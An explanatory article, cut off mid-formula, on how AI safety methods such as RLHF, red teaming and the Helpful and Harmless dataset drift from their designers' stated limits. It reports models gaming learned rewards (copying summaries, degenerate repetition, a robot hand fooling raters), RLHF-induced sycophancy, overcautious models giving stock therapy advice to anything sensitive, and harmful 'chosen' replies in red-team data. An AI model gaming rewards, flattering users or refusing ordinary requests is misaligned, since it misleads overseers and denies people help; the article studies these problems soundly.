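# How AI safety methods drift from their designers' stated limits when industry adopts them

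## What counts as drift, and how a safety method reaches a product

AI safety methods are techniques for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, finding its faults, or telling outsiders what it can and cannot do. Most start as a research paper or a public release of data or code. A method's proposers are the people who first described it or released the data or tool for it. Its adopters are the companies, research groups and governments that later use it.

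Proposers of a safety method usually write down what it cannot do or how people should not use it. These are the method's stated limits, and drift is adoption that departs from any of them. Drift can be accidental or deliberate, so the term does not imply bad faith. Its effects can be harmful, harmless, or even good if the proposers were too cautious.

A written limit and a later adoption exist side by side for learning from human preferences, a public dataset of such preferences, training on users' ratings, red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), model cards (short documents on a model's intended uses, test results and caveats), and the rule against grading reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Whether any of these drifted comes down to four questions:

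1. What limit did the proposers write, where, and when?
2. Who adopted the method?
3. How did the use depart from the limit?
4. What followed?

The definition of drift does not include harm, so a clear departure from a method's stated limits counts even if it has no known consequence, and a bad outcome without such a departure does not count.

### Claims, uses and conditions

An adopter can depart from a limit in what it claims, in what it does with the method, or in what it leaves out.

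Drift in claims means that someone credits the method with more than its proposers did. In an invented example, an insult filter's inventors write that it catches only crude language, and a company advertises the same filter, unchanged, as proof that its chatbot is harmless.

Drift in use means applying a method to something its designers ruled out. For example, researchers might write that their conversation filter is only for adults, and a toy maker might install it in a talking doll.

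Drift in conditions means that a safeguard the designers required is missing. Suppose the designers of an automatic grader require a person to recheck one answer in ten, but an adopter runs it without any rechecking.

Some of these kinds of drift are much easier to document than others. Claims are public, but a missing safeguard is usually a gap in a company's internal process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and evaluated. Having few documented cases of drift in conditions is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

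### How developers make a language model

Several of the methods at issue are steps in training, so it helps to know what the steps are.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed a model an enormous body of text and adjust its internal settings, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world, but which developers have not yet trained to be useful. Predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models.

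Post-training is meant to close that gap. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good behaviour. The training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. To produce these scores, Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors rank several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. They then used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored the answers in place of people. The whole procedure is called reinforcement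 learning from human feedback, or RLHF. By its own measure, contractor preference, it worked well. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to those of GPT-3.

Developers have since varied this method, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes two variants. Direct preference optimization trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

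Post-training takes far fewer resources than pretraining. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's public announcement of InstructGPT, put it at under 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base-model stages of the 32-billion-parameter model, including pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised chips, and post-training took about nine. The two figures do not show that post-training's share has grown, because calendar days do not measure compute and the nine days include repeated runs to find good settings. Both suggest that adding a method at this stage to an existing model takes little compute or time compared with pretraining.

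After training, developers build the model into a product with filters, web access and a chat window. After release, they collect users' reactions and often fine-tune the model again.

### From a paper to a legal duty

RLHF is a convenient example of how a method gets from a laboratory into a product, because each stage left a document behind.

In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and co-workers used human judgements to train a small language model to continue texts in a given style and to summarise articles. They wanted to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". They called the results mixed. About 5,000 judgements were enough for style, but the summarisation model mostly copied sentences from the article even after they collected 60,000.

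Public code followed when Von Werra, Belkada and colleagues (2020) released *TRL*, a free software library for this kind of training. They noted that their implementation of the reinforcement learning step largely follows the paper by Ziegler and co-workers. In their usage example, the reward is a bare number, with a comment that it "could be any reward such as human feedback or output from another model". This is sensible engineering, not drift, but a programmer could adopt the procedure without learning the reasons for it. Data can spread in the same way. Ettinger and colleagues published the training data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of Olmo 3 so that others could make changes at any stage.

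The company stage came on 27 January 2022, when OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, the paid service through which other firms' software uses its models. OpenAI described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. The same organisation, and some of the same people, both proposed and adopted the method. The researchers had noticed that RLHF made the model worse at some academic tasks. They reduced this loss by mixing some of the original pretraining data back into training, partly because companies are less likely to adopt a safety technique that makes their models perform worse.

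OpenAI opened its product announcement by describing models "much better at following user intentions than GPT‑3", as well as more truthful and less toxic. It stated the limits further down the same page, where it wrote that the models were "far from fully aligned or fully safe" and that the average contractor's preference may be the wrong target, for instance where a text mostly affects a minority group. In a footnote, it added that InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3 on sexual content, violent content and the denigration of protected groups when tested on customers' prompts.

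Law is the last stage a safety method can reach, and other methods have reached it more visibly than RLHF has. The AI Act's *Article 55* (2024) requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in the European Union to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act's *Annex XI* lists red teaming as an example of such testing and requires the same companies to describe, where applicable, how they adapted the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify how its rules take effect. In California, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report, which they can include in "a system card or model card". A system card is the long safety and capability report that developers publish with a major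 model.

Neither Annex XI nor the California section states what red teaming or a model card cannot show. Legislators adopted the names of the methods and left it to companies and regulators to decide whether to consult the original caveats.

Not every method passes through these stages in order. OpenAI published its detailed InstructGPT paper and its product announcement in the same year, and the public code was older than both.

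### What drift is easily confused with

**Malicious use.** Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the techniques developers use to stop a chatbot from explaining bomb-making can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision. Their examples include China's internet regulator, which reportedly has companies prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This use is wrong because of its purpose, whether or not the method's designers stated any limits, and the method may be working exactly as they said it would.

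**Plain failure** can happen without anyone departing from a stated limit, as in two cases that Ziegler and co-workers reported in 2019. In the first, they told labelers to penalise inaccurate summaries but said nothing about copying. The labelers wanted to work fast and favoured summaries that copied, so the model learned to copy. In the second, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that labelers had been told to rate lowest. The copying did teach the researchers something about the method's limits, and a later adopter who ignored that lesson could count as a case of drift.

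**Reasoned adaptation** is harder to separate from drift, and health-care researchers have thought about it for longer than anyone in AI. Clinics nearly always change a treatment they take up from a published trial. *The FRAME* (Stirman, Baumann and Miller, 2019) presents a scheme for recording such changes, based on 170 articles and interviews with 55 mental health providers and administrators. In this scheme, any change is a modification, and an adaptation is a modification planned to improve the fit with a new setting. A change is "fidelity-consistent" if it preserves the core elements that make the treatment work, and "unknown" if neither theory nor evidence settles what those elements are. The scheme also records who decided on the change and why. Departures can be useful, because rigid adherence to a protocol can keep hospitals from taking up a treatment at all, as *Exploring modifications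 to rapid response systems in Norwegian hospital units* points out.

Much of this carries over to AI safety methods. Replacing the reward model with a rule that checks arithmetic is a deliberate modification of RLHF, but a modification doesn't necessarily breach a limit. An adopter who takes the reason for a limit seriously, tests whether it still holds in the new setting and publishes the result has adapted the method. Knowing about the limit and simply going ahead anyway is drift, even when it is deliberate. However, Stirman and colleagues measure a change against what makes a treatment effective, which trials can establish. For many AI safety methods this is probably unknown, so drift has to be measured against the limits the proposers wrote down. Those limits can be mistaken, in which case an adopter may depart from them without losing anything.

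**Safetywashing**, a word modelled on "greenwashing", is an accusation about how people present themselves. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses it for advertising gains in general capability, such as those from training a larger model, as progress on safety. In everyday use it often implies that the person making the safety claim knows it is misleading. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that one can measure a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, which makes the charge hard to prove. Showing drift requires only a dated document and an account of what the adopter did, so it can be done without knowing the correct approach or judging anyone's motives.

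### Warnings that came too late, or from someone else

A warning counts as a limit from which an adopter can drift only if the method's proposers stated it before the adoption. Other criticism is easy to mistake for such a limit because a widespread method attracts so much of it. Ball and Hackemann's paper, for example, appeared in 2026, four years after RLHF became the default in OpenAI's service, and neither of them proposed RLHF. Even if their warning is entirely correct, a company that adopted the method in 2022 did not depart from it, because it did not yet exist. Criticism that outsiders published before the adoption can show that a problem was foreseeable, which matters for judging the adopter, but it is not a limit that the proposers set.

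The dates of proposers' own caveats also need checking. When OpenAI published its limitations section for InstructGPT in January 2022, InstructGPT models had already been in beta on its API for more than a year, and the version that customers used from January 2021 had learned from demonstrations alone, with no reward model. The 2022 caveats therefore can't be used as evidence that the beta drifted. They can be used to assess a company that trained a chatbot with RLHF in 2023, because they had been public for a year by then.

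## Learning from human preferences: a first step that became the standard method

The method behind InstructGPT began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. To teach a simulated robot to do backflips, the researchers watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the better one from each. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of their time, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

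Later versions of RLHF still rely on human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning. The reward model is needed because people are too slow to judge everything the agent does. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, and in the 2017 experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of it.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model gives each answer a single number, but raters don't supply that number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the full paper on OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments, describes first asking raters to score texts from 1 to 10. Good raters often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as raters got used to the changing model. The researchers switched to asking raters which of four texts was best.

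With two answers, a and b, the link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952 called the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as a's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

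Suppose the reward model gives answer a a score of 1.5 and answer b a score of 0.5. From the gap of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers a. The rater chooses a. The training error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which here is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the rater had chosen b, the loss would have been −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and the correction would have been larger. Because the rater chose a, training moves the scores further apart, say to 1.7 and 0.3, which raises the predicted probability to 80% and lowers the loss to 0.22. The reward model goes through tens of thousands of such comparisons.

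Only the gaps between scores matter in this formula. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change any prediction, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. The scores also don't show whether raters disagree or are undecided. If 73 of 100 raters firmly prefer a and the other 27 firmly prefer b, the best-fitting gap is 1. It is also 1 if all 100 raters are torn and each would pick a 73% of the time.

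### Training against the scores

In the last step, the language model writes answers and learns to raise this quantity:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. The average of log(π/ρ) over the model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the model has moved from the starting model. Training therefore maximises reward minus β times KL, and β sets how strongly it penalises that movement.

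If training has raised the probability of answer a from 2% to 10%, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.61. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.16, and a's reward falls from 1.5 to 1.34.

The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from text that resembles the starting model's, so its scores may be meaningless for very different text. When Ziegler and colleagues dropped the penalty in a test that rewarded cheerful writing, the model produced strings like "easily easily easily!" Even with a penalty, too much training against a reward model eventually makes answers worse, which is relevant to the ChatGPT incident of April 2025.

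Ziegler and colleagues also give a formula for the model that would score best under this rule. Its probability for each answer is proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the two answers from before start out equally likely and answer a scores one point higher. If β is 1, the ideal model produces them in a ratio of 2.7 to 1, or 73% to 27%, the same as the raters' split. If β is 0.1, the ratio is e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so the model would almost never give an answer that more than a quarter of the raters preferred. Actual training stops short of this ideal, and Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap after two million samples. But a low β still moves the model toward it, so the product can end up almost always giving an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

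### What raters can judge

The 2017 paper has no limitations section, but its results show some limits. With human raters, the system never learned to beat the first level of the game Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In another experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons from simulated raters at the start of training. When trained this way on Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning" rather than collected once at the beginning.

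Raters preferred the summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' model to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. This worried the researchers because the model mostly copied sentences, and raters seemed to be rewarding something other than what the researchers meant by quality. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it. A model can do well on such a test by learning what those people reward, even if they reward the wrong thing.

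Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked much more closely with the raters in the follow-up project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with each other. The results improved a lot. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on examples.

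Some flaws remained even on this fairly simple task. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model tested on this scored it higher only 63% of the time, which means it was biased towards longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues described the method as suitable wherever "it is feasible for humans to evaluate the quality of model outputs", and named tasks where this is hard as future work. This is the clearest limit in the founding papers, and it depends on the task, not on the company or the product.

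### Whose preferences the model learns

Stiennon and colleagues also wrote that, for tasks where people disagree about good behaviour, it is "likely not appropriate" to treat researchers' labels as the gold standard. They wanted people from the groups the technology affects to help define good behaviour, and they wanted developers to hire these people as raters.

Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues described in detail whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. Contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, chose the better answers. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, so their idea of a useful task also shaped the training. A customer's interests can differ from those of its users, and the researchers gave the example of a company that wants people to spend as much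 time as possible on its platform. For most of the project, OpenAI took its customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks.

The researchers said they weren't claiming that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They had shown that the technique could align a model to a specific group for a specific application. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, most comparisons went to only one contractor each, so the data usually couldn't show where people disagreed.

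They were also careful in describing their results. During training, contractors put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about those. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the models invented facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But they were no less biased on two standard tests, and when told to be toxic, they were much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought this tendency to follow even harmful instructions was perhaps the models' greatest limitation. They added that their approach didn't directly address the problems that would arise only with superhuman systems.

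### Limits that better practice can't remove

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide the known problems into tractable and fundamental ones. A problem is tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if solving it fully would take something that is no longer RLHF. They admit that the distinction isn't sharp. The survey was written when GPT-4 and Google's Bard were new, but most of its arguments don't depend on the models of that year.

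Careless raters, unrepresentative raters and missing information are all tractable problems. In one robotics project, raters judged a simulated hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to an object without approaching it. Giving the raters a better view would help.

Other problems remain even when evaluators can see everything and have unlimited time. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Because the reward model learns from evaluators' approval, a confident wrong answer can receive a higher reward than a hesitant right one. Training then rewards whatever misleads evaluators, including sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the sycophancy in existing models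 RLHF causes.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Casper and colleagues imagine actions of type A, which a rater always values at 1, and actions of type B, which the rater values at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a score about 0.4 higher. With more data of the same kind, the reward model would only converge more reliably on the wrong ranking.

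Most of the survey agrees with what the proposers had already written. Ziegler and colleagues knew that raters use shortcuts, and Ouyang and colleagues knew that no model can match everyone's preferences at once. The survey adds the argument that some of these problems are permanent and that developers should therefore combine RLHF with safety measures that fail in different ways. It warns that this is difficult because many of the same problems affect other methods.

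The same distinction applies to newer training methods. Direct preference optimization still learns from people's comparisons, so the problem of whose comparisons to use remains. Verifiable rewards need no human rater and so avoid the limits of human judgement, but people's values rarely differ on the tasks these rewards suit.

### The plan to go further

At least one of the proposers saw getting past the limits of human judgement as the purpose of the whole project. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a system's actions and train it to produce the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, and perhaps to fail completely, because consequences are hard to evaluate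 and a system might behave well until it was strong enough to overpower its overseers.

He was more interested in methods that help the evaluator. In amplification, a person works with AI assistants to judge something they couldn't judge alone. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who is right. Both learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought even the basic version of this was impractical. RLHF was meant to show that it was practical, so that people would work on its deeper problems. He hoped to have a first prototype of amplification with language models around the end of 2018.

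Older papers support this retrospective, which deserves some suspicion because its author is defending his own work. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gave two proposals, amplification and debate, as the reason that learning from people in natural language mattered for safety, and called their own work "a step in the direction of scalable reward learning for language". In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues still described RLHF as a building block for such proposals.

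Christiano describes RLHF's move from research into products as deliberate. His team wrote the 2020 summarisation paper to refine the method until it seemed ready for production, and some team members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021, a year before InstructGPT became the default. He still stands behind the work, but he objects to treating any improvement in RLHF as progress on alignment. He wrote that people should reject a "vague association" between the two, and that each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

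### Where adoption departed from the limits

Companies did not drift simply by using RLHF in products. The researchers who proposed it wanted it used, and some of them did that work themselves. Stiennon and colleagues did recommend a thorough study of potential harms before anyone deployed their models in user-facing applications. But that advice was about their own summarisation models, which had learned from offensive and biased posts on Reddit, and it allowed deployment after the study. Calling RLHF a first step also didn't rule out using it while people worked on the next one.

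The advice on raters is a better candidate. InstructGPT covered far more contested subjects than summarisation, and Stiennon and colleagues had wanted raters from affected groups in such cases. OpenAI instead chose its contractors partly for how closely they agreed with researchers. Several people, including Christiano, co-wrote both papers. This fits the definition of drift in conditions, but it is a mild case. The 2020 advice was hedged, and OpenAI also tested whether applicants could recognise and respond to sensitive prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors weren't representative, and suggested that raters from minority groups might sometimes deserve extra weight.

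OpenAI handled Ziegler's warning about using the same raters for training and evaluation more carefully. It hired other contractors who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who had. This shows that the model hadn't only learned the quirks of a few individuals. It doesn't show whether contractors in general reward the right things, especially as both groups came from the same suppliers.

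By contrast, researchers mostly had reasons for departing from the advice to keep collecting feedback during training. Ziegler and colleagues followed it in 2019 and found that continuous collection made quality control very hard and brought no benefit for simple style tasks. They recommended collecting feedback in batches, and Stiennon and colleagues did so. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were of outputs from models trained only on demonstrations, and some were of outputs from models already trained with RLHF. The researchers tested the reason for the original advice, found where it held and published the result.

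In 2022, OpenAI said in both the paper and the product announcement that its models weren't fully aligned or fully safe. The paper's abstract calls fine-tuning with human feedback a "promising direction". These statements don't support the strongest form of the common criticism that companies took a technique for matching raters' preferences and advertised it as a solution to alignment.

The paper's own wording drifts somewhat, though. Ouyang and colleagues say early on that the procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a specific group rather than to any broader notion of human values. In their lessons for other researchers, they write only of "increasing model alignment" at modest cost, and they call RLHF a "low-tax alignment technique", meaning that the model loses little performance on other tasks. Their main evidence for the increase is that contractors preferred the answers.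 Someone who reads only the lessons may miss the earlier qualification and come away with a broader claim.

By 2023, according to Casper and colleagues, RLHF had become developers' main way of fine-tuning language models before release, "with the goal of producing safe models aligned with human objectives". This describes the developers' goal and isn't evidence that any of them claimed to have achieved it. Christiano names no company in his complaint about the vague association. The claims have probably drifted in the way people talk, but this drift is much harder to trace to a particular company statement than the charge suggests.

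### Whether RLHF sped up commercial AI

A separate criticism is that safety researchers brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more pleasant to use and therefore more profitable. This criticism is about the consequences of adoption rather than drift, because none of the four founding papers set a limit of this kind. People argued over it at length in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

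The main critic there thought that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released two months earlier. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic estimated its effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first found that figure unreasonable. He found it reasonable once he learned that the critic was counting all AI investment in 2023, which they guessed at $200 billion to $500 billion. The two still disagreed on most other points.

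| Question | The critic | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| How much did RLHF contribute to ChatGPT's impact? | At least half of it | Little, since training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect |
| How much sooner will human-level AI arrive because of ChatGPT? | Roughly 8 to 16 weeks | Probably 1 to 4 weeks |
| Would others have developed RLHF anyway? | Not soon, since almost no other laboratory had set it up | Yes, once it mattered commercially |

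Both acknowledged that these estimates are guesses. Christiano separately guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language model training at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. That figure isn't comparable to the critic's 8 to 16 weeks, which covers the whole effect of ChatGPT.

The disagreement depends largely on whether supervised fine-tuning would have been enough. Two OpenAI models offered a natural comparison, because the company had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Another commenter had talked with the older model and with ChatGPT, and found ChatGPT clearly better. But others pointed out that the newer model might also have had different training data, which would make the comparison unreliable.

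The critic later brought up Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was notorious for its hostile replies. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, but one well-known commentator guessed that it was built without RLHF. If so, RLHF might make the difference between a usable product and an unusable one. Someone else replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that even older models without RLHF did not, which suggested poor training data.

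The InstructGPT paper contains better evidence than either example. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred the full RLHF model to one trained only on demonstrations. This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well. However, the test measured human preference, which is what RLHF trains for, and the weaker model had imitated demonstrations, not the highest-rated answers. The result also can't show how much of ChatGPT's popularity came from better answers. Christiano and others gave more credit to its free, simple chat window and to the fact that few people had noticed how good the underlying models already were.

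Another commenter objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argued, then safety researchers achieved little by doing it first. Christiano replied that most scientific work only makes things happen sooner, and that starting on RLHF earlier meant starting earlier on what came after it. But he conceded that the follow-up work had mostly failed on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small models, but he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred.

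## The Helpful and Harmless dataset: what its documentation ruled out and how it was used

The human comparisons that RLHF needs are slow and expensive to collect. In April 2022 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began releasing its own for free. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) released comparisons of how helpful a chatbot's replies were and promised a second set about harm. They hoped such releases would become standard practice among safety researchers.

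The two sets together are called the Helpful and Harmless dataset, or HH-RLHF, and hold about 160,000 comparisons. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the dataset, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it.

### Picking the worse reply

Anthropic hired crowdworkers, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to chat with 52-billion-parameter language models. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there.

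In the helpfulness conversations, workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to get the model to say something toxic or to help with something like a bank robbery, and they picked the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues chose this design because they wanted workers to be able to trick the model as thoroughly as possible, and because some workers in early versions of the experiment had found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply.

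The published files label one text in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the harmlessness data, the "chosen" reply is the one the worker did not select, and the label means only that the worker thought the other reply was worse.

Anthropic's researchers gave workers no definition of harm and let them follow their own intuitions. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller one with more checking. They later checked their own judgements against the workers' and found that the two agreed about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with similar projects at OpenAI.

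### What the "chosen" replies contain

Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 conversations, a random tenth of the harmlessness data, and sorted the chosen replies into three groups. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were unhelpful because the model produced gibberish, repeated the question or said it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful because the model went along with the request or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups.

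In one conversation, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The rejected reply suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The chosen reply asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick from instead.

The auditors call this an "illusion of choice" and write that annotators preferred a failed reply to a toxic one. Describing this as a preference is a little misleading, because the annotators were looking for the worst reply and did not have to endorse the other one. The high share of bad "chosen" replies is therefore less surprising.

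The workers also had very different ideas of what counted as a harmful conversation. Some asked about violent crime, while one asked the model what it would write with alphabet soup. Every comparison has the same weight in training, however harmful the conversation.

The auditors labelled the conversations themselves, and most were labelled by only one person. When they labelled 400 items a second time, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The totals changed little (for example, 54 replies were labelled acceptable in one round and 60 in the other), so the overall shares are more reliable than any single label. However, the second round's reported counts add up to 413, so at least one of them must be wrong.

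*Elephant in the Room* (2024) separately reports similar faults in the data and describes a filtered version without the toxic, vague, empty and repetitive examples. In one toxic example, the chosen reply tells the user to "get a new mom". In some other pairs, the chosen and rejected replies are identical.

Other preference data also includes preferred replies that are harmful. In BeaverTails, a later dataset partly based on Anthropic's, annotators judged 45% of the preferred replies harmful, according to Chehbouni and colleagues. Unlike Anthropic's dataset, BeaverTails labels each reply as safe or unsafe, so users can find and remove the harmful ones.

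### What Anthropic warned against, and when

A reward model can learn from two bad replies because its training depends only on the gap between their scores. From the detective's conversation, it learns that one suggestion is worse than the other. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the chosen reply and makes the model more likely to produce it, so a model fine-tuned on this conversation learns to suggest framing a homeless friend.

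Anthropic's documentation warns that "Training dialogue agents on these data is likely to lead to harmful models", a sentence that *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) quotes in an appendix. Anthropic had itself used the data to train a reward model for its dialogue agents, so the warning only makes sense if it refers to training directly on the conversations.

It is unclear when Anthropic added this warning. The version of *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that quotes it also cites work from 2024, so the quotation doesn't show that the warning existed in 2023. In an undated copy of the data repository's README, Anthropic describes the data as "intended for research purposes, especially research that can make models less harmful" but doesn't warn against supervised training. That copy includes the harmlessness data, so it is later than the April 2022 paper. Someone who downloaded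 the data from a page like this could have missed the warning.

The limits in the 2022 paper can be dated firmly, but they are milder and slightly different in scope. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues wrote that the harmlessness data are "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". They recommended that anyone training a harmless chatbot collect new data in which workers mostly pick the better reply.

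This advice came from problems with RLHF, the researchers' intended use for the data. Earlier in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well on harmful requests. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. Their data contained few examples of this because workers had steered each conversation towards the worst reply. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

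Anthropic soon relied less on these labels. *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, describes how the company trained its initial helpful models on human helpfulness comparisons alone, then used AI feedback to make them harmless. The researchers used human harmlessness comparisons only to train baseline models.

### Training on the replies directly

The clearest departure came from the AI company MosaicML (2023), which released MPT-7B-Instruct on 5 May 2023 under a licence that permitted commercial use. It had fine-tuned the model on Anthropic's data and a set of instructions from the software company Databricks. MosaicML also fine-tuned a chatbot, MPT-7B-Chat, on Anthropic's data and four other datasets. Bianchi and colleagues cite the chatbot as an example of the use Anthropic warned against.

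Two points favour MosaicML. Nobody has shown that the warning was public in May 2023, and the OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, lists the Anthropic part of the company's instruction data as a filtered subset. Filtering could have removed many of the worst replies. But the footnote in the 2022 paper was a year old by May 2023, and it applied to any attempt to teach good behaviour with the harmlessness data.

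The other route to supervised training was a research method. Also in May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the variant of RLHF that does without a separate reward model. They took the formula for the ideal RLHF model and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x)

As before, π is the model in training and ρ the starting model. Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels out. For a chosen answer a and a rejected answer b, the loss is:

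loss = −ln sigmoid(β · ln(π(a|x) / ρ(a|x)) − β · ln(π(b|x) / ρ(b|x)))

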